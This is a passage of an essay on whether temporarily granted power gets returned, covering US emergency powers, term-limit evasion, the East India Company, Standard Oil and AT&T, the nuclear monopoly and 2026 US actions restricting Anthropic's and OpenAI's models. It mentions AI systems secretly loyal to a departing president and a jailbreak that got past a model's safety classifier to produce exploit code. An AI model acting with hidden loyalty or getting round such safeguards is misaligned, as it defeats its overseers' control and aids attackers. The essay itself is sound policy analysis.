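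That last safeguard lasted seven years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an executive decision this way and has to pass a law instead. So in 1985 Congress changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Under the original rule, Congress would have prevailed over a president who disagreed with it, but the amendment's sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, argued that such a disagreement would produce an impasse under either rule, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The amendment reduced the support a president needs to keep an emergency going from about half of one chamber to a little over a third, or 34 senators if everyone votes.

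In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts. The House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto, so the emergency continued.

On 11 February 2026, the House voted 219–211 to end an emergency that Trump had used to put tariffs on Canadian goods, according to USQuery's *HJRES-72*. The Senate had passed a similar resolution by 51 to 48 in April 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026) expected Trump to veto the House measure if it reached him. With the same turnout, overriding a veto would take 287 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate. Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs, and he issued an order ending them. The ruling removed the main use of the emergency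 but did not end the emergency.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared under the act by 24 June 2026. On that date, 47 were clearly in force. Ten others were more than a year old, with no end or current renewal listed. Fortune (2019) reported that 31 were in force in January 2019.

| Age on 24 June 2026 | Emergencies clearly in force |
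|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 13 |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 |
| Over 20 years | 12 |

Half of these emergencies were more than eleven years old. The oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, had lasted 46 years. In September 2026, Trump also renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the September 11 attacks (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

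The one-year limit has done little because the president decides whether to renew. The Brennan Center's list includes an emergency concerning Iran that technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and that is still in force. Of the 34 emergencies that were ended or that expired with a replacement already in place, presidents ended 32. Congress ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023, through a resolution that President Biden signed.

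*Chadha* explains only part of this. Congress had its stronger power for seven years and never used it, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end an emergency between 1980 and 2005. By early 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end one. Most emergencies impose sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or terrorists, and few politicians want to be seen helping them. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) found that emergencies under the main sanctions law often last nearly a decade.

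Public pressure has sometimes ended emergency powers without a successful vote. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush suspended wage rules for federal construction contracts in the affected area. Members of his own party objected, a Democrat introduced a resolution to end the emergency, and Bush reinstated the rules after eight weeks.

No president has used these emergencies to stay in office, so they are better evidence of how temporary powers become routine than of how democracies fall. Several proposals would end emergencies unless Congress approved them, much as the proposed hardware licences would stop an AI chip from working unless somebody renewed its permission. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a 2019 bill under which a declaration would have expired after 30 days without approval. A June 2026 draft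 from Rep. Roy's office (2026) would require Congress to pass a joint resolution for each renewal.

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, the law professor Somin (2026) argues that presidents often treat emergency powers as blank checks. He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want short deadlines, congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Under these proposals, an emergency would end if Congress did nothing, instead of continuing as it does now, and a president would need majorities for dozens of renewals.

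### Presidents who reach the end of their terms

Term limits are a harder test, because a president who obeys one has to give up the whole office. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys every attempt to evade one since 2000, using data on 234 incumbents in 106 countries. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office, and about a third of those attempts failed.

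If 90 presidents reached their term limit, about 60 would leave without trying to stay, 10 would try and fail, and 20 would succeed. Outside the strongest democracies, about half try to stay. If a third of those attempts also fail, 30 of 90 presidents would remain in office. Most presidents leave, but a one in three failure rate would be alarming in a safeguard against permanent rule.

All of the presidents changed the constitution, reinterpreted it or found a way around it rather than openly ignoring it. These methods had very different success rates.

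| Method | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 60% of attempts |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | Every attempt |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | All but one attempt |
| Delay the election | About two-thirds of attempts |
| Install a successor and control them | About a third of attempts |

Popular resistance defeated most of the presidents who tried and failed to stay in office. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament building as it prepared to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he resigned the next day after 27 years in power. Versteeg and colleagues note that a constitutional amendment is a visible event that opponents can organise around, which fits Weingast's argument that citizens need an obvious signal to act together. Two-thirds of attempts to stay in office involved an amendment, so presidents often gave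 opponents such a signal.

Courts did much worse. Only Colombia's court stopped an attempt, and courts helped in 30% of the attempts that succeeded. Niger's constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, but he dissolved it and stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him the following year.

Handpicked successors were often unreliable. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa backed Lenín Moreno for president in 2017. Moreno broke with him within months and held a referendum that restored term limits, which prevented Correa from returning as president. A president who leaves office has to trust a successor who has both power and their own ambitions. AI systems secretly loyal to the departing president could remove this risk, since they might still obey that president after the successor took office.

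*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them run again later. Indira Gandhi's return as India's prime minister in 1980, after her defeat in 1977, shows why losing power can be tolerable. Similarly, people who control a superintelligence might resist a six-month suspension of their access less than a permanent ban, although they might use the time to prepare for their return.

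### How long dictatorships last

Some rulers seize power outright, or stay so long that their power is no longer temporary. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, those averages would imply annual risks of roughly 11%, 7% and 4%.

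Geddes attributes the difference to what the people in charge want. Many officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing, and they can return to their barracks with their careers intact. Party factions usually gain more by sharing office than by splitting. A personal dictator's inner circle may lose everything when he falls, so its members have reason to defend him. A small group controlling superintelligence would probably resemble that inner circle more than the officers, unless its members had a safe way out.

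When a dictatorship falls, power often does not return to the public. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. About half of the regime changes they recorded replaced one autocracy with another, much as Augustus followed Caesar.

These averages also come from regimes whose rulers needed human soldiers and officials, so we can't use them to estimate the average for a regime that needed neither.

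### Which safeguards went with a return of power

| Case | Time limit | Who could extend it | Whom the armed forces followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman dictators | Six months | Normally nobody | The Republic | Power returned |
| Sulla | None | No extension needed | Sulla | He chose to leave |
| Caesar | One year, later life | A Senate full of his supporters | Caesar | Assassination and civil war |
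| German cabinets, 1923 | Under six months | A Reichstag with rival parties | Their own commanders | Power returned |
| Hitler | Four years | A Reichstag of his followers | Hitler | Defeat in war |
| Gandhi | None after parliament approved | No extension needed | The state | Power returned after an election |
| US emergencies | One year | The president | The state | Many renewed for decades |

In early Rome and in Germany in 1923, rulers gave back power they had been granted for a short time. They could not extend the time limits alone, whereas American presidents have repeatedly renewed one-year emergencies. Rulers also tended to give back power when the armed forces were not loyal to them personally. The exceptions are Sulla, who left although his soldiers were loyal to him, and the American emergencies, which nobody has needed soldiers to end.

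Seven cases can't show that any of these features caused the result, and some other cause may explain both the safeguards and the outcome. A country with strong parties and a professional army is more likely both to write strict limits and to enforce them. Copying its rules into a country with weaker institutions might achieve little.

The two German crises are a better comparison because they took place under the same constitution, ten years apart. However, Stresemann accepted parliamentary government, while Hitler wanted to destroy it. A ten-week limit in 1933 would have forced another vote while the Social Democrats were still a legal party, but the frightened deputies who passed the act in March might well have renewed it in June.

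The term-limit figures have a similar problem, because presidents choose their methods. They probably ask a court to reinterpret the constitution only when they expect the judges to agree, so the high success rate doesn't mean the method would work for a president facing independent judges. Presidents who expect huge protests may never try to stay in office, so counting only failed attempts may understate how much the threat of resistance achieves.

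The case for independent renewal depends less on these correlations, because in any country a renewal vote can't stop a ruler who controls the people voting. A time limit can help only if it takes effect before the ruler gains that control. The Enabling Act gave Hitler's government its powers for four years, and the government banned every rival party in less than four months.

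## How chartered companies and technological monopolies have lost their power

Governments have also lent public powers to companies, often for a fixed term. On 31 December 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, the sole right to English trade with Asia. The grant was for fifteen years, and according to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*, the Crown could revoke it on two years' notice if it harmed the state. Britain took over the Company's powers in 1858, after the Company had ruled much of India for a century with an army that was at times twice the size of Britain's.

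Unlike its Dutch rival, the English East India Company received no explicit powers to wage war or conduct diplomacy in its first charter, according to an analysis accompanying *Charter of the East India Company*. The company armed its ships anyway, and around 1670 King Charles II let it command troops, mint money and make war and peace.

### Why the Crown did not revoke the charter in the 1690s

In 1692, the House of Commons asked King William III to dissolve the East India Company. By then the charter required three years' notice, and nine judges advised him that the Company could keep trading until the notice ran out. The Crown had also promised not to let anyone else into the trade during that time. According to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 10*, the King said in a message that November that he was afraid to give notice, because the Company would have little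 reason to look after a trade it was about to lose and nobody could replace it for three years.

He asked the Company to accept new rules instead. It agreed in writing, then rejected almost all the important ones. One proposal would have limited its joint stock to 21 years. The Company replied that this would make it "ridiculous all the World over", and compared the limit to forcing a man to plant an orchard and later remove his trees.

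The Commons asked again in February 1693. That year the Company missed a tax payment, which legally voided its charter, but the King issued a new one in October, according to an early account transcribed by Linguistic DNA. The historian William Dalrymple, in an essay republished as DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, writes that the Company was then using its shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament.

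In 1698, Parliament chartered a rival East India company, whose investors lent the government £2 million. The old Company's shareholders bought £315,000 of the new stock, and the two companies merged about a decade later. The economist Dan Bogart finds that the monopoly was insecure until the mid-eighteenth century, because kings and parliaments kept authorising competitors and demanding loans. The threat to end the Company's privileges was therefore real, but the government often used it to raise money.

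### What the Company gained between renewals

The Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. It could now pay soldiers out of Indian taxes without asking London for money. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 50,000 soldiers and 20 million subjects. Writing for ProMarket, the political scientist Swati Srivastava draws on the records of 16,740 Company meetings between 1678 and 1795. She finds that after the conquest the Company's leaders, in London as well as India, began to treat their authority as their own rather than as lent by the Crown.

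The East India Company used its power badly. It raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps ten million, according to Gautam Mukunda's column *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (The Star, 2026). Two years later the Company ran out of money. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, and in return the Company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its territory, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*.

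Many of the legislators who had to control the Company also had money in it. Mukunda says nearly a quarter of the Commons owned its stock or took its pay in the 1770s, while Dalrymple says about 40% of members were shareholders. Neither figure shows how these members voted. By the late 1780s about 45 members had made fortunes in India, but they never acted as a bloc.

In 1783, the minister Charles James Fox proposed to put the East India Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. Opponents feared that his allies would gain control of its many well-paid jobs. King George III let it be known he would treat any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. Pitt's act the next year left most appointments with the Company but put its policies under a government board.

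| Year | Change in the Company's powers | What the Company held by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | Fifteen-year trade monopoly | Ships and investors' money |
| 1773 | Parliament creates a governor-general and council | Bengal and its taxes |
| 1784 | A government Board of Control can direct policy | Bengal, plus territory around Madras and Bombay |
| 1793 | Twenty more years | Land taken from Mysore, in the south |
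| 1813 | Twenty more years, but without the monopoly on trade with India | Delhi, and an army of about 200,000 |
| 1833 | Twenty more years of government, but no more trade | Most of India, directly or through allied rulers |
| 1853 | Rule continues until Parliament decides otherwise | Nearly all of India |
| 1858 | The Crown takes the territory and the army | – |

From 1793 to 1833, Parliament took away more of the Company's commercial rights each time it renewed the charter, while the Company kept conquering territory. The Victorian Web recounts that in the 1833 debate, the radical member James Silk Buckingham called it "preposterous" to leave a joint-stock company in charge, but Parliament renewed the Company's rule. By then there was no obvious replacement for its administration, much as there had been none for its trade in 1692.

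### How long Britain took to gain control

Dalrymple's essay in DT Next counts 85 years from Parliament's intervention in the East India Company in 1773 to the takeover in 1858. But *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937) argues that the system Parliament set up in 1784 did not change fundamentally until 1858. On that view, ministers had the legal authority they needed by 1784, eleven years after Parliament intervened.

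British ministers had less control over the East India Company in practice than in law. The journey to India took about five months, so a governor-general might wait ten months for an answer to a question. The India Act of 1784 condemned wars of conquest, yet Marquess Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought several. London replaced him but kept most of the territory. Ministers often liked what the Company won, so not every conquest shows that they had lost control.

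Parliament also impeached Warren Hastings, a former governor-general, for corruption and abuse of power. His trial began in 1788 and lasted seven years, and the House of Lords acquitted him.

In 1857, Indian soldiers in the East India Company's army rebelled, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territory and armed forces to the Crown. The Company protested with a petition drafted by one of its officials, the philosopher John Stuart Mill.

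The East India Company could hardly have done more to resist the transfer of its powers to the Crown in 1858. Its directors lived in London, where they could be arrested, and much of its largest army had just rebelled. The Crown had its own regiments in India and controlled the sea route home. Even so, many of the Company's European soldiers objected that they had never enlisted with the Crown, and about 10,000 took a discharge.

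In 1833 Parliament had guaranteed the Company's shareholders an annual dividend of 10.5% for forty years, paid from Indian taxes, and they kept receiving it after the Company lost power. Indians did not regain control of their country, which the British government ruled for another 89 years.

### The bank that needed a new law to survive

The Second Bank of the United States lost its power much faster. Congress chartered it in 1816 for twenty years. It held the federal government's deposits and issued banknotes that people used across the country, and the government owned a fifth of its stock. Its influential friends included Daniel Webster, a leading senator who was also one of its paid lawyers.

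In 1832, four years before the charter of the Second Bank of the United States was due to expire, its supporters in Congress passed a bill to renew it. President Andrew Jackson, who thought the Bank gave a rich few too much power, vetoed the bill. The Senate voted 22 to 19 to override him, short of the two-thirds needed. The veto ended the Bank because it needed a new law to continue, whereas presidents can now use the same power to keep a national emergency going by vetoing a resolution to end it.

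Andrew Jackson moved against the Second Bank of the United States before its charter expired. In 1833 he decided to stop depositing federal money there, though by law that decision belonged to the Treasury Secretary. When the Secretary refused, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who stopped the deposits. The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut back lending, hoping that the economic pain would force Congress to renew the charter, but the cuts mostly convinced people that the Bank was too powerful.

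The Senate censured Jackson and refused to confirm Taney, as the American Battlefield Trust's *National Banks* recounts, but neither vote saved the Bank. Its federal charter expired in 1836, and the United States had no similar institution for the next 77 years, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Monster of Chestnut Street*. The Bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter until it failed in 1841.

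Like the Company, the Bank had money and allies in the legislature, but unlike the Company, it had no soldiers or territory and couldn't collect taxes. It was also easier to replace, at least for the government's purposes, because state banks could hold the deposits. Biddle could hurt the economy for a few months, but he couldn't force Jackson to sign a bill.

After the Bank closed, a financial panic broke out in 1837, and economists disagree about how much the closure contributed. The fight also gave Jackson more control over where public money went, and he favoured banks run by his political allies. The Richmond Fed concludes from the conduct of both men that a central bank is dangerous if nobody checks it, and also if it can serve partisan or personal interests.

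### What happened to the owners of Standard Oil and AT&T

Around 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. A Pennsylvania grand jury had indicted Rockefeller for conspiracy in 1879, but the case never came to trial. AT&T ran most US telephone service for much of the twentieth century and made most of its own equipment. In 1913, it settled an antitrust dispute by promising to sell its telegraph company and let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines.

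| | Standard Oil | AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| First major suit to break it up | 1890, by Ohio | 1949, by the federal government |
| Federal suit that succeeded | 1906 | 1974 |
| Break-up | 1911 | 1984 |
| Years from the first major suit | 21 | 35 |
| Years from the suit that succeeded | 5 | 10 |
| Companies afterwards | 34 | 8 |

In 1892, Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust that controlled the business. The owners reorganised and eventually put the whole business under a company in New Jersey, where the law was more favourable. A licensing authority could face the same problem if a developer moved its models to another state or country.

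When the Justice Department sued AT&T under antitrust law, the Defense Department argued that breaking up the company would harm national security, and in 1956 the Justice Department settled for much less. AT&T kept its equipment maker but had to license its patents and stay out of most other businesses. In 1981 defense officials objected to a later case, but the head of the antitrust division refused to drop it, and AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

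Neither break-up took much from the owners. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in every successor company, and investors soon decided those shares were worth more than they had thought. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the stock, and his fortune is usually estimated at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. He had already retired from daily management, so he lost less authority than a working chief executive would have.

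AT&T's shareholders kept their shares and received stock in seven new regional companies. Its managers lost control of local telephone service, but the separation didn't last everywhere. Between 1997 and 2006, one of the regional companies acquired three of the others and AT&T, and took the AT&T name. Similarly, two of the largest pieces of Standard Oil became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999.

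Competition had begun to weaken Standard Oil and AT&T before the courts acted. New oilfields in Texas gave Standard Oil new rivals, and its share of refining had fallen to roughly two-thirds by 1911. MCI, a small company that used microwave towers, was already selling long-distance calls when the government sued AT&T in 1974. The lawsuits may therefore have done less to weaken the monopolies than their timing suggests.

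### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had suggested the Soviets could take twenty years.

Many people wanted to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons by agreement. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once these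 controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss how to check compliance. The Americans would have had to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet government to stop its own programme and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

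Historians disagree about whether any wording could have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin had ordered a full-speed bomb programme in August 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from this history, includes the conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. Boudreaux, one of the researchers it covers, argues that rivals will never consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China would have the same objection to the international AI project that Forethought designed, which gives the United States 52% of the votes.

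The American nuclear monopoly ended quickly because many people outside the American government understood the science. Soviet physicists were capable, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs gave them details of the American design. British scientists had helped build the first bombs, and they remembered enough to build their own by 1952, even though Congress had cut off Britain's access to American nuclear secrets in 1946. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if the leading team's security matched that of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

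### Why the United States did not stop its rivals

Some people, including Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to start or threaten a nuclear war before the Soviet Union had a bomb. It did neither. It had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and crews needed days to assemble one. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949, an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

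President Truman also rejected preventive war, and the public had little wish to start another war. We can't tell how much of this restraint was moral, because the military odds were also poor. The atomic bomb was not decisive, so the case is weaker evidence that a leader with a decisive weapon would hold back.

Superintelligence might give its holder better options for stopping a rival than the atomic bomb did. A bomb can destroy a laboratory, but a superintelligence might also find the laboratory, sabotage it secretly and design the next bomb. A government that could stop a rival quietly, without a world war, might be much more tempted to do so than Truman was.

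The United States also kept its nuclear weapons after its monopoly on them ended. It had about 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and it went on to build thousands. Similarly, a rival that catches up with the leading AI project could stop that project from dominating everyone else but leave the people who control it in charge at home.

### Which cases resemble an AI developer

A private AI developer in 2026 has more in common with the Second Bank than with the East India Company at its height. It has no territory, and its offices and data centres are in countries whose governments have police and armies. But it has money to spend on politics. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one congressional primary in New York. Still, the winner was a candidate who had sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed.

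*The Invisible Charter* compares frontier AI companies to the East India Company because countries come to depend on systems they can't audit, copy or refuse. Dependence protected the Company in the 1690s and in 1772, but the Company became much harder to control after 1765, when it could pay an army from its own taxes. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its systems earned enough that it no longer needed investors and could run weapons or factories without outside help. It might also deploy those systems where its own government had little control. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) describes signs of this in space, where private firms are gradually taking on some of the work of governing.

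Governments can move much faster than Parliament did. In October 2020, Jack Ma, a co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. Within days, the authorities stopped his finance company, Ant Group, from listing on the stock market, and later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. Dalrymple takes this as proof that states can still control corporations. The episode also involved a head of government removing a rival centre of power, which should worry anyone who thinks heads of government are the main danger.

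The antitrust cases are the closest legal precedent for splitting up an AI developer. Each Standard Oil refinery could go to only one of the 34 successor companies, but a court could give every successor of an AI developer a copy of the same superintelligence. That would spread power among more controllers but also create the many owners of dangerous AI whom Herd fears. If the court gave the weights to only one successor, the others would get little more than the buildings and chips.

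A state AI project looks more like the American nuclear programme. From 1947, that programme divided control at home by having a civilian commission keep the bombs and requiring the president's order before the armed forces could get them. Any international agreement would have to solve Baruch's problem of who gives up what first. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite even for a weaker body, an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and notes that the UN's 2024 digital compact didn't mention one.

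All these comparisons fail for the same reason, which is that each monopoly faced people whose power or knowledge it didn't control. The British Crown had soldiers who didn't work for the Company, and Jackson had an elected office that the Bank couldn't take away. Standard Oil and AT&T obeyed the law because federal marshals could have enforced it. The Soviet Union had its own physicists, and Britain's scientists still knew how to make a bomb after Congress cut them off from American research. If AI systems did most of the research that led to a superintelligence, there might be no outside scientists who knew enough to build another, even among people who had left the project or been dismissed from it.

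## How access to AI models was cut off and restored in 2026

In 2026, the US government was still more powerful than AI developers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, and within hours the company withdrew them from all customers worldwide. The models became available again on 1 July. That year, Anthropic also held back a model on its own initiative, OpenAI delayed one at officials' request, and the Pentagon stopped using Claude after a dispute over permitted uses. Nobody involved had a superintelligence, but these cases are the best recent evidence of who can cut off whose access to AI.

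### A restricted model and a voluntary framework

Anthropic introduced Mythos in early April and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company warned the consequences for the economy, public safety and national security could be severe. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. For two months, Anthropic alone decided who could use it, inviting organisations to use it for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

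The White House responded with an executive order. President Trump planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, and signed a narrower version on 2 June (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026)). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials.

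The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary framework, so it didn't yet exist when the Commerce Department acted ten days after the order.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable, which was for the general public, has much stronger safeguards than Mythos, which was for Glasswing members. When a user asks Fable for help with what looks like hacking, a smaller AI system called a classifier blocks the request and sends it to an older model.

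Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, found a way to bypass the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on the Friday.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. They applied to everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's employees.

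In theory, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Americans would lose access too, and used export law to take a model off the US market. That may be right, but a hastily written order would have had the same effect.

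### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department can, without public consultation, send a company an "is informed" letter that requires it to apply for a licence immediately. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never for a restriction this broad.

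The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used this regulation to restrict access for Canadians and Britons too.

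The harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Customers send text to the model and get text back, while the weights stay on the company's machines. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of Fable never see its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology. The department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

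The department's best reply is probably that a foreign company could ask Fable millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough. Under the rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that customers run isn't an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to rule on them. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from much of the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue something stronger than carelessness, such as that officials exceeded their legal powers.

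### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks gave the administration's side (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said that a company both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown officials the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the administration had turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

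The official who spoke to Axios gave a somewhat different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. If that had been the main purpose, better safeguards on Fable wouldn't have been enough to end the restrictions. But the restrictions ended after Anthropic improved its safeguards, which fits Sacks's account better.

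Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only spoken evidence. It understood that the jailbreak was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws it had seen Fable find this way were minor and already known.

Two weeks of testing supported the company's position. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted this result, but other researchers could repeat the test on the same models. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable took very little capability away from an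 attacker who had read Amazon's report.

On 12 June, officials had a warning about the model from a credible company, but they didn't have those results. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said the model's abilities were too dangerous for the public. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition. But worry about a jailbreak would justify a short pause more easily than an order that applied to every foreigner and gave no reasons.

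### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Executives including Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went to see Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June, Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed off until after a third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day but was still negotiating wider access to Mythos.

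By then it had trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic made several promises as well:

- Government testers would get earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.
- The company would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
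- It would give the government staff time and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of the promises continued work Anthropic was already doing. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to cooperate on standards and releases but gave no details, so it is hard to tell which promises were required for approval.

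The Commerce Department didn't formally consult other agencies before it imposed the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export bureau, told a House committee in July that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic later warned investors that the government might take similar action again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

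### OpenAI's delayed release

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

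The delay lasted 12 days. OpenAI could legally have refused, but Anthropic had just lost its best products for two weeks after reportedly turning down a request to pause. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a request made under those conditions is voluntary in name only. OpenAI also wanted good relations with the government, which may have been part of why it agreed, but the Anthropic case gave every other developer a reason to agree too.

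### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In the Pentagon dispute, the government cut off its own access. It wanted contracts that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The military then had to stop using Claude, and defence contractors couldn't use it in their government work.

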